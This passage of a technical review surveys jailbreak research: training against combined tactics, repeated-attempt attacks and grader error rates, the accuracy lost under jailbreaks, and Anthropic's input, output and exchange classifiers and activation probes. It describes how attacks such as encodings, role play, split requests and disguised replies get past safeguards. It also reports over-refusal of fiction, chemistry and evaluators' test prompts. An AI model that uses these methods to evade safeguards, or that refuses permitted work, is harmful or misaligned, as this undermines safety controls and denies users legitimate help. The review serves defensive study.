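Training on plain requests did little against combined attacks. Training on harmful examples of both kinds stopped almost all of them, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. With all four kinds of example, it did well on both measures. Its general abilities barely changed, though it scored slightly lower on one instruction-following test and higher on a conversation test.

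The harmless look-alikes also seem to have helped against the human-written templates, which came from a separate collection. Those templates succeeded 36.7% of the time when the look-alikes were left out of training, compared with 14.0% for the full mixture. Plausibly, a model that sees jailbreak wording around both harmful and harmless requests can't rely on the wording and has to learn from the request itself. Leaving out the look-alikes also meant less training data, which may explain part of the difference.

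### Unseen combinations and unseen techniques

The 1.7% comes from 2,000 test prompts made by the same process and from the same tactics as the training data, so the test was easy in one respect. But many of the combinations must have been new to the model. About 5,700 tactics make 16 million possible pairs. The model trained on 50,000 combined attacks and 50,000 harmless look-alikes, each with at most seven tactics and therefore at most 21 pairs, so it saw at most about 13% of those 16 million pairs. This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need to train on every combination of known techniques.

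Jailbreak techniques missing from the training data are harder for models to resist. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it before replying. A version trained only on data from WildJailbreak did worse than one trained on more varied jailbreaks, particularly against techniques absent from training, even though WildJailbreak draws on thousands of tactics from real users.

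In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much the choice of training attacks matters. They had an attacking model learn by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests, without showing it any existing jailbreaks. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse the rewrites and tested it on five families of attack that were not in its training. On a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a cut of 43%. When they repeated the procedure with training attacks from just one of the five families, the cut was 29%, and the model improved far less on the families least like that one.

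That supports training on attacks that a model discovers itself rather than on attacks from a single known method, but a score of 0.272 is still high. Against an attack that revises its wording after each refusal, the trained model refused only 15% of prompts on one benchmark, up from 8% before training, and 11% on the other, unchanged from before. Two more rounds of attack and training raised the average reduction to 76%.

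*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* reports much better results against an adaptive attacker. The researchers trained models to respond to a jailbroken request as they would to the plain one. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and rewarded it for getting harmful answers. The attacker succeeded on 97% of requests to models without this training and on about 1% or fewer after it. One of the three models was gpt-oss-20b, so further training may be able to largely remove the weakness that Shida and colleagues found in it. However, nobody has tried their combination on the retrained model, and the attacker was a small model with a fixed number of training rounds. The size of the improvement over the older method used for comparison is also uncertain, because the paper gives conflicting figures for that method.

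A more direct test would train a model on a set of techniques and some of their combinations, hold back the other combinations, and report success on each group separately. None of these experiments did that. WildTeaming's test comes closest because random selection made most pairs new.

### The cost to harmless requests

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used roughly a thousand examples to train Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, to give jailbroken requests the same refusals it gave the plain versions. On two sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9% and from 47.2% to 8.4%. The tests mixed jailbreaks from training with unseen ones, so the attack success rate for unseen ones alone could be higher.

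The model also became less helpful. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. On WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes, it fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues had left out training examples that would counter over-refusal, to compare methods in isolation. They expect that adding such examples would solve the problem. WildTeaming's results support this, but they come from a much smaller model.

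The kind of harmless example used in training seems to matter. Markasserithodi and colleagues balanced their refusal examples with ordinary harmless requests, and the trained model refused none of 100 new requests of that kind. But it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe questions, including 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy and 8% of those that were safe because they concerned a game or a story. They give no XSTest figure for the model before training, so it's unclear how many of these refusals the training caused. The model's score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mostly because of lower scores on reasoning.

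Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction or role play, so a model that refuses such prompts blocks the kind attackers rely on most. Claude v1.3 seems to have had the same trade-off in 2023. It is a poor trade-off for a service that novelists and game designers use, because their harmless prompts are refused too. WildTeaming's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks suggest that developers can avoid much of this over-refusal.

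Some training methods also damage abilities unrelated to refusal. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on a fixed set of refusals brought its accuracy below 10% on tests of science, maths and following instructions. The newer method, in which the model learns from its own current replies, preserved much more of the model's ability. The two methods were about equally good at stopping the adaptive attacker on gpt-oss-20b, so a developer comparing only attack success rates would have had no reason to prefer the newer one.

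## Experiments with repeated attempts and how their success is scored

Most of the experiments on combined techniques tried each input only once or a few times. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues instead retried each of 159 requests, varying it each time, until an automated grader flagged a harmful answer or they reached the limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech.

| | Text | Images | Speech |
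|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71–72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no speech input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each request was asked once in plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them (one request in the set) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 100 attempts, the rate for Claude was already 41%. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Attacks on the Gemini models took more attempts, with only 22% to 30% of the eventual successes coming within the first 100. Adding a second known technique cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude from about 6,000 to 274.

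Circuit breakers, a defence that changes the model's internal workings to interrupt harmful output, made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a small Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% for a similar model without them.

These results come from models that developers have since replaced. The tests mostly measured trained refusals, without the layers of defence that surround a leading model today. Hughes and colleagues also turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

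Forecasts based on the first 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech.

### Counting from stored attempts

A tester who has stored many attempts at a request can work out how often a shorter attack would have succeeded. If k of M stored attempts succeeded, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

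1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. Zhang and colleagues used this formula in *Depth, Not Breadth*. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, it gives a 27.3% chance of success within 10. Putting the observed 3% into the ordinary retry formula gives 26.3%, which is slightly too low on average because of Jensen's inequality. The exact formula can't go beyond the M attempts that the tester stored.

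It also assumes that the stored attempts really are different, which wasn't true of Zhang and colleagues' own first tests.

The number of attempts must also not depend on their results. Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request after the first success, then estimated the success rate for fewer attempts by drawing the stored attempts in random order. The success was always the last attempt stored, so shuffling could only move it earlier. For a request with a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 9.5%, but this method would give 28% on average. Their figures for 100 attempts are therefore probably too high, although the final rates are unaffected. A curve that starts too high also rises too slowly, which may partly explain why their forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final rates.

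### Two graders, one set of replies

Biroli tested five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Two of the Qwen models were used to check forecasts made from 100 variations against results from 10,000. Two automated graders, Granite Guardian and a classifier from the HarmBench test suite, scored the same replies from these two models to 400 requests.

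The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 with Granite as the grader. They were off by less than 1.1 with HarmBench, and also when both graders had to agree that an attempt succeeded. A straight line on logarithmic scales was off by a factor of 1.4 at best and 20 at worst.

The success rates depended heavily on the grader. On 12 million replies from the smaller Qwen model, Granite flagged 4.4% as harmful and HarmBench 0.3%. In the run of 10,000 variations, Granite flagged at least 90 replies to each of the 400 requests. HarmBench flagged none for 5 requests, and for 39 requests the two graders never flagged the same reply. Whether this model can resist any request over 10,000 attempts therefore depends on which grader is used.

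Biroli labelled 500 of the replies by hand, without seeing the graders' verdicts, to find out which grader was right. Only 14% of the replies that Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged and 88% of those both flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 replies that Granite alone flagged were harmful, so the apparent success there was almost entirely grader error.

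HarmBench was more precise than Granite but missed more harmful replies. Of the harmful replies that at least one grader caught, HarmBench found 30% and Granite found 85%. Both graders also missed some, as 3 of the 96 sampled replies that both had passed were harmful. At that rate, roughly 119,000 of the 3.8 million replies that both passed were harmful, about four times as many as the two graders caught between them. This estimate is very rough because it rests on three replies, but it would put the true share of harmful replies at about 3.7%. Granite's figure of 4.4% would then be close to the true share, even though most of the replies it flagged were harmless.

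Biroli's experiments are good evidence about how success grows with retries, but they can't show how often a guarded frontier system would fail. The models had no classifiers around them, and nobody could ban the attacker. In most runs, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which a user of a hosted service can't do. A check on one model that changed the text itself gave a curve of the same general form. Biroli also set the noise for each model so that a typical request succeeded on about 1% to 5% of attempts, so the starting level was partly Biroli's choice. On a frontier system, most requests may start with a far lower success rate, and some may have no chance of success.

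### How grader errors add up

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the retry formula applies to a grader's mistakes as well as to a model's. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly flags a fraction f of its replies. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the grader reports at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

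FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe replies when Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels. At that rate, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 90% of requests after 100 attempts at each. This doesn't affect FAR.AI's results, because its test for a universal jailbreak requires success on three quarters of requests and doesn't pick the best of 100 attempts at each. The grader chosen for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flags 37.9% of safe replies, and at that rate five attempts per request would be enough to reach 90%.

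False positives matter more as models get safer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 0.1% of attempts, and a grader with a false positive rate of 2.3% catches every harmful answer. The grader will flag about 2.4% of replies, and only one flag in 24 will be correct. If developers then cut the rate of harmful answers tenfold, the flagged share will fall only to about 2.3%, so the improvement will be hard to detect.

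Missed jailbreaks distort this kind of measurement less. If a grader misses a quarter of harmful answers at random, an attack seems to need a third more attempts than it really does. The error is worse if the grader always misses the same kind of answer, because more attempts don't correct it.

In practice, false positives aren't fully independent, since some replies and requests confuse a grader more than others. If the errors fall on a few requests, the apparent success rate is lower than it would be with independent errors. But in Biroli's data, errors were common on the requests where real successes were rarest. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies to the 20 hardest requests, which would give an apparent success rate of 76% after 100 independent attempts.

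*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem across several kinds of attack, based on human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated grader had flagged. People judged only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% by the paper's counts, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other graders did little better than chance. They would do better on ordinary replies, which include the obvious refusals that this sample left out. But a retrying attack stops at the first flagged reply, so its score depends on flagged replies. The paper found that such attacks gained more than most from false positives.

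Hughes and colleagues reduced the error by reading every flagged reply themselves and rejecting the false positives. They counted a reply as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if the answer was incomplete. But when a search had stopped at a false positive, the request counted as a failure, although more attempts might have succeeded. They say this is why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request, so that the result doesn't depend on one verdict.

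A language-model grader may also give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts a success only if several gradings all confirm it. If a grader marks a borderline reply as a success 20% of the time, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.03%. Repeated grading removes random errors but not errors the grader makes every time.

### From 100% to about 42%

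Nguyen and colleagues also showed how much the grader matters when there is no jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each, with the same wording and a common default randomness setting. In their main experiment, one attempt at each of these requests had produced no successes under any grader.

The researchers used three automated graders. The simplest looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which used a written rubric to score how specific and convincing each answer was. One researcher also reviewed the replies informally. The table also gives the results for two kinds of jailbreak that they tested on three small models.

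| Grader | Unchanged requests, 100 attempts | Translation into less common languages | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 80% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Model with a rubric | 50% | 2.7% | 37.3% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% | | |

The 100% means only that each request got at least one reply without a stock refusal. Some of those replies were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Success meant even less for the translation attacks, because in 31 of the 50 selected replies from one model, the model only translated the request back into English. These attacks ranked first of eight under the refusal-phrase check and last under the rubric.

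The rubric is not always the strictest grader, since the trained classifier counted no successes for the fictional scenario. The 50% is also uncertain. Nobody had checked this grader's accuracy on such replies, and a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce 50% after 100 attempts on a model that never failed. The manual review makes that unlikely, because the reviewer's judgments closely matched the rubric's results on the cases examined. But the reviewer had no written criteria, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment. The safest reading is that repetition alone got real harmful answers to a substantial share of these requests from an old model that had refused them all on one attempt.

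### What the attacker gets

An answer that a grader counts as harmful may still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak works. Few people can judge whether dangerous instructions are correct, so they used harmless questions with known answers, in maths and biology. They trained or instructed models to refuse these questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

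(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak

The jailbreak tax is measured against the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. Accuracy with the jailbreak counts only questions that the model answered, so a low success rate doesn't add to the tax.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, but only about 8% under the worst attack on that set, a 91% loss. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. Reversing the refusal instruction did not reduce accuracy, which shows that the loss came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instructions to refuse. The researchers also reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, to test the refusals already built into Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two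 attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the loss of accuracy was as high as 26%.

Larger Llama models, up to 405 billion parameters, did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that among newer models, the more capable ones did lose less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they kept the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting lost 7.7%, and still did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

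The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used encodings in 19 of their 28 jailbreaks, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the question. Nikolić and colleagues used no ciphers, so their larger models had less chance to benefit from better decoding. Greater capability thus helps the attacker as it did in 2023, when GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

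Jailbreaks still reduced accuracy on harder work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more, so an attacker who adds techniques to get past a refusal may get worse answers. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. Small losses can compound over many steps. If accuracy on each step falls from 90% to 83%, the chance of getting ten independent steps right falls from 35% to 16%.

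Retrying helps an attacker get past a refusal more easily than a wrong answer, because an attacker can see that a model has refused, but a novice may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong.

Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax to argue that a model is safe. That seems right, because the tax shrank with each more capable class of model, and some attacks barely reduced the best model's performance. Their evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions, and most of the jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The evidence shows how much capability an attacker would keep after a successful jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

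### What a success rate has to state

A success rate is usable only if it is reported with the number of attempts at each request, whether the wording changed between them, and when the testers stopped. It also needs a baseline in which the plain request gets the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack which rewrites the request had a 64% success rate on one model, compared with 32% for the fictional scenario. When they gave the fictional scenario five attempts instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%.

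A test report should define success and give the grader's error rates on replies to the same kinds of attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful answers as successes, and a study that doesn't will get lower success rates from the same replies. The report should also say whether the grader helped to choose the attacks. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B wrote the prompts for the attack that scored highest under the Qwen3-30B grader.

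The choice of requests matters because their difficulty varies so much, and their number limits how precisely the success rate can be measured. For example, 25 successes on 50 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 63%. A study must also state whether its percentage counts requests or individual replies, and report its settings, including the model's exact version, its randomness, its system message and the safeguards that were running.

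Reported in full, the 50% from Nguyen and colleagues means that Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer scored above 0.5 on 25 of 50 requests from a public test set. The model received each request 100 times, unchanged, at a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.8 and with no outside safeguards. An unvalidated Qwen3-30B grader scored the answers.

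## Experiments with input and output classifiers

Most of the experiments on combined and repeated attacks tested a model's own refusals. A hosted service also screens what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic has published detailed tests of two such screening systems, Constitutional Classifiers (January 2025) and its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026). For both, Anthropic reported how long people spent attacking the system, how many ordinary requests it blocked and how much computing power it used.

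### Building a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, a set of written rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones included high-school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests on every subject, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed the occasional refusals from the replies.

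The team then added copies of the examples, disguised as attackers might disguise them. Software translated them, paraphrased them and applied known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. Each copy kept the label of its original. For the first version, a language model also read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new attacks. The team dropped this step from a later version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too close to the forbidden subjects.

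The harmless examples limit false alarms. Some covered everyday tasks, such as writing a product pitch. Others covered harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as computer viruses, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise chemical weapons specifically. Contractors supplied more harmless requests. Adding the examples based on the allowed list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. If a classifier is better at separating harmful from harmless text, its developer can set a stricter threshold without blocking more innocent users. The classifiers also worked better when the team built them from a model with no safety training, probably because safety training teaches a broader definition of harm than the constitution's.

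After each token t of a reply, the output classifier computes a score z_t, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability of harm. Because the service stops the reply as soon as this probability crosses the threshold, the highest value so far is the one that matters. Training on the highest value alone can be unstable, because each example then corrects the classifier at only one token. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on a mixture:

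p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

The weight ω starts at 0, so that every token counts, and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier that recognises a complete harmful reply may still stop it too late. The system caught 96.7% of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would already have seen harmful information by the time the reply stopped. Counting those as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

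### What each classifier catches

The output classifier reads only the reply, so disguising the prompt doesn't help an attacker if the model answers in plain language. In the tests, this classifier did better against prompt disguises missing from the training data than against familiar ones. The new disguises tended to make the model's answers worse, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that the odd-looking answers were easier to catch.

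The input classifier blocks any prompt that tries to set up a code, whatever the subject, to catch requests for replies that make no sense without the prompt. It can also stop an attack before the model writes anything.

To measure what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from a bug bounty against different versions of the system. Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. The rate was probably this low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Safety training cut it to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

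The input classifier therefore stopped about six in seven of the attacks that had got past safety training, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. The experiment doesn't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because it has no result for the output classifier alone. The prompts were also fixed, so nobody could adapt them to each version.

### The bug bounty and the public challenge

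For the bug bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well, on a list of key details, as a typical answer from a model without safety training.

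None of the 113 reports submitted succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When full detail was required, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant managed six across several reports. The most successful attacks mainly exploited the grading, by making the questions milder or by producing very long answers that happened to contain some of the listed details. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but only because of a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply, which even perfect classifiers wouldn't have prevented.

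The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for any commercial service. The bug bounty is therefore good evidence that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, but not that they can do so in a system people could use.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial answers would help someone with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to work. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with partial help. Based on the best of their 183 testers, they gave an attacker full help on 60% of steps and partial help on the others, for an average of 77% per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about one in 500,000. The calculation doesn't account for attackers asking again after a step fails, so it probably overstates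 the protection, though few attackers would do as well as the best tester.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 people got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, using techniques such as encodings and role play. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one.

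The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a real service it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and updated the defence. Still, members of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week.

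### The first system's costs

The improved version of the first system stopped more than 95% of automated attacks and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. It covered only chemical weapons. A version built with the same methods to cover the prototype's wider range of weapons would have flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

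The false alarms mainly affected people asking about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of real users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so some of the mistakes happened because the classifier wasn't good enough at chemistry.

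The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of Claude traffic, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600. Most of the classifiers' work was therefore processing inputs, nearly all of which were harmless.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the first system. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. They could also get a harmful reply past the output classifier by having the model answer in disguised terms. In both cases, recognising the harm required reading the prompt and reply together, and neither classifier examined both.

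Such attacks made the model less useful. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Because the two results differed so much, it seemed that attackers might find a version that reduces accuracy less, so the team didn't want to rely on the loss of accuracy as protection.

Its solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the prompt still in view. A harmless-looking substitute for a chemical's name is much easier to spot next to the prompt that introduced it. The team didn't need a new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well when it read whole exchanges. However, the exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced, and the system cost 50% more to run.

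### A cheap first stage

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

In the first cascade, the second classifier used about three times as much compute as the first and received about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore averaged 1.3 times the compute of the first classifier alone, and the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

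A cascade differs from defence in depth because an attack that the first stage fails to flag never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%, which is more than either stage alone. Harmless users benefit, because the service blocks only what both stages flag. Developers can therefore make the first stage very sensitive, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and let the second stage correct its false alarms.

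### Probes on the model's activity

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

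A probe that judges every token separately produces many false alarms, because one unusual token can push its score over the threshold. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. It also had to deal with examples that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. The label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly treating the harmless opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the error at token t a weight proportional to

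exp(z̄_t / τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty, provided that it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm is very costly, as it would be for a real user.

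The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Since all three had learned from the same kind of training data, this supports the view that layers should use different information. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason to run a second check before blocking anything.

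In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The service then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. It refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags go ahead after the second check.

Other developers report similar advantages for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detected misuse better than separate language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Alfano, Stein and colleagues tested a more elaborate probe on AI agents in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a large language model that read the text. Running it on one extra processor reduced the system's output speed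 by 0.6%. But they set the threshold to flag up to 5% of harmless agent sessions, which would be far too many for automatic blocking.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. This is plausible, but *HARC* found attacks on open models that suppressed the internal signal for harmfulness. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's probe is that people who attacked the complete system mostly failed.

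### How much the redesign improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often testers found a high-risk attack, meaning one that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The first row shows their own version of the 2025 design.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Testers' queries | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
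| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing power required when it guards Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests, because there were so few successful attacks. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk attacks on the exchange classifier and about four on the final system. They found two and one. If the rate hadn't changed, results that low would occur by chance about one time in four for the exchange classifier and one time in seven for the final system. Together, the three newer systems had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and chance would produce a gap that large only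 about one time in 20. A real improvement is therefore likely, but the experiment can't rank the three newer designs. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between rounds.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody found one in the two-stage cascade's bug bounty either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bug bounty without a winner is therefore weak evidence about what a determined expert team could do.

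How much over-refusal fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05% for the final one. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and measured it on production traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The two-stage cascade without a probe refused less than the final system. The team measured the final system's rate by running it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. These rates include any harmful requests that the systems rightly refused, so the true false positive rates can't be higher than these.

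Rates this low are possible only when the forbidden subject is narrow. Anthropic deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that a precise and robust classifier takes time to develop, and that waiting for one would have delayed the model's release. Releasing the model earlier meant more false alarms for biologists and for professional model testers. The news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to a weaker model.

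### Which defences are worth combining

Anthropic tested its own classifiers on its own models, whereas Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared defences that anyone can add to a model. They collected 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences were of three kinds: guards that screen the prompt, methods that modify the prompt before the model reads it, and guards that screen the exchange afterwards. Attacks in the same family all got the same number of queries per request, from 5 to 80 depending on the family.

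Luo and Han first tried the attacks on six models without added defences. Well-known persona templates succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a lower rate than when the same requests were made plainly. They therefore dropped these templates and tested the defences against five stronger attacks. They measured each defence's average percentage reduction in the success rate on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

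A defence that works well alone may add little to others. The table below shows how well each defence worked alone and what share of the remaining successful attacks it stopped when Luo and Han added it to other defences. The last column is calculated from their averages over all five attacks, so it is only a rough guide.

| Defence added | Reduction alone | Added to | Share of remaining successes removed |
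|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (prompt) | 54% | WildGuard | 34% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (prompt) | 70% | WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 | 56% |
| Perplexity filter (prompt) | 19% | The three guards above | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 (exchange) | 67% | WildGuard | 44% |
| GuardReasoner (exchange) | 67% | WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 | 18% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (exchange) | 16% | The three guards above | 7% |
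| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 (exchange) | 84% | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% |

GuardReasoner did as well as Llama Guard 3 when tested alone, but it was largely redundant because the other two guards had already caught most of what it caught. The perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, was weak. It removed about the same share of attacks whether or not the other guards had gone first, presumably because it uses a different kind of information. But adding it made the system less useful, so it wasn't worth including.

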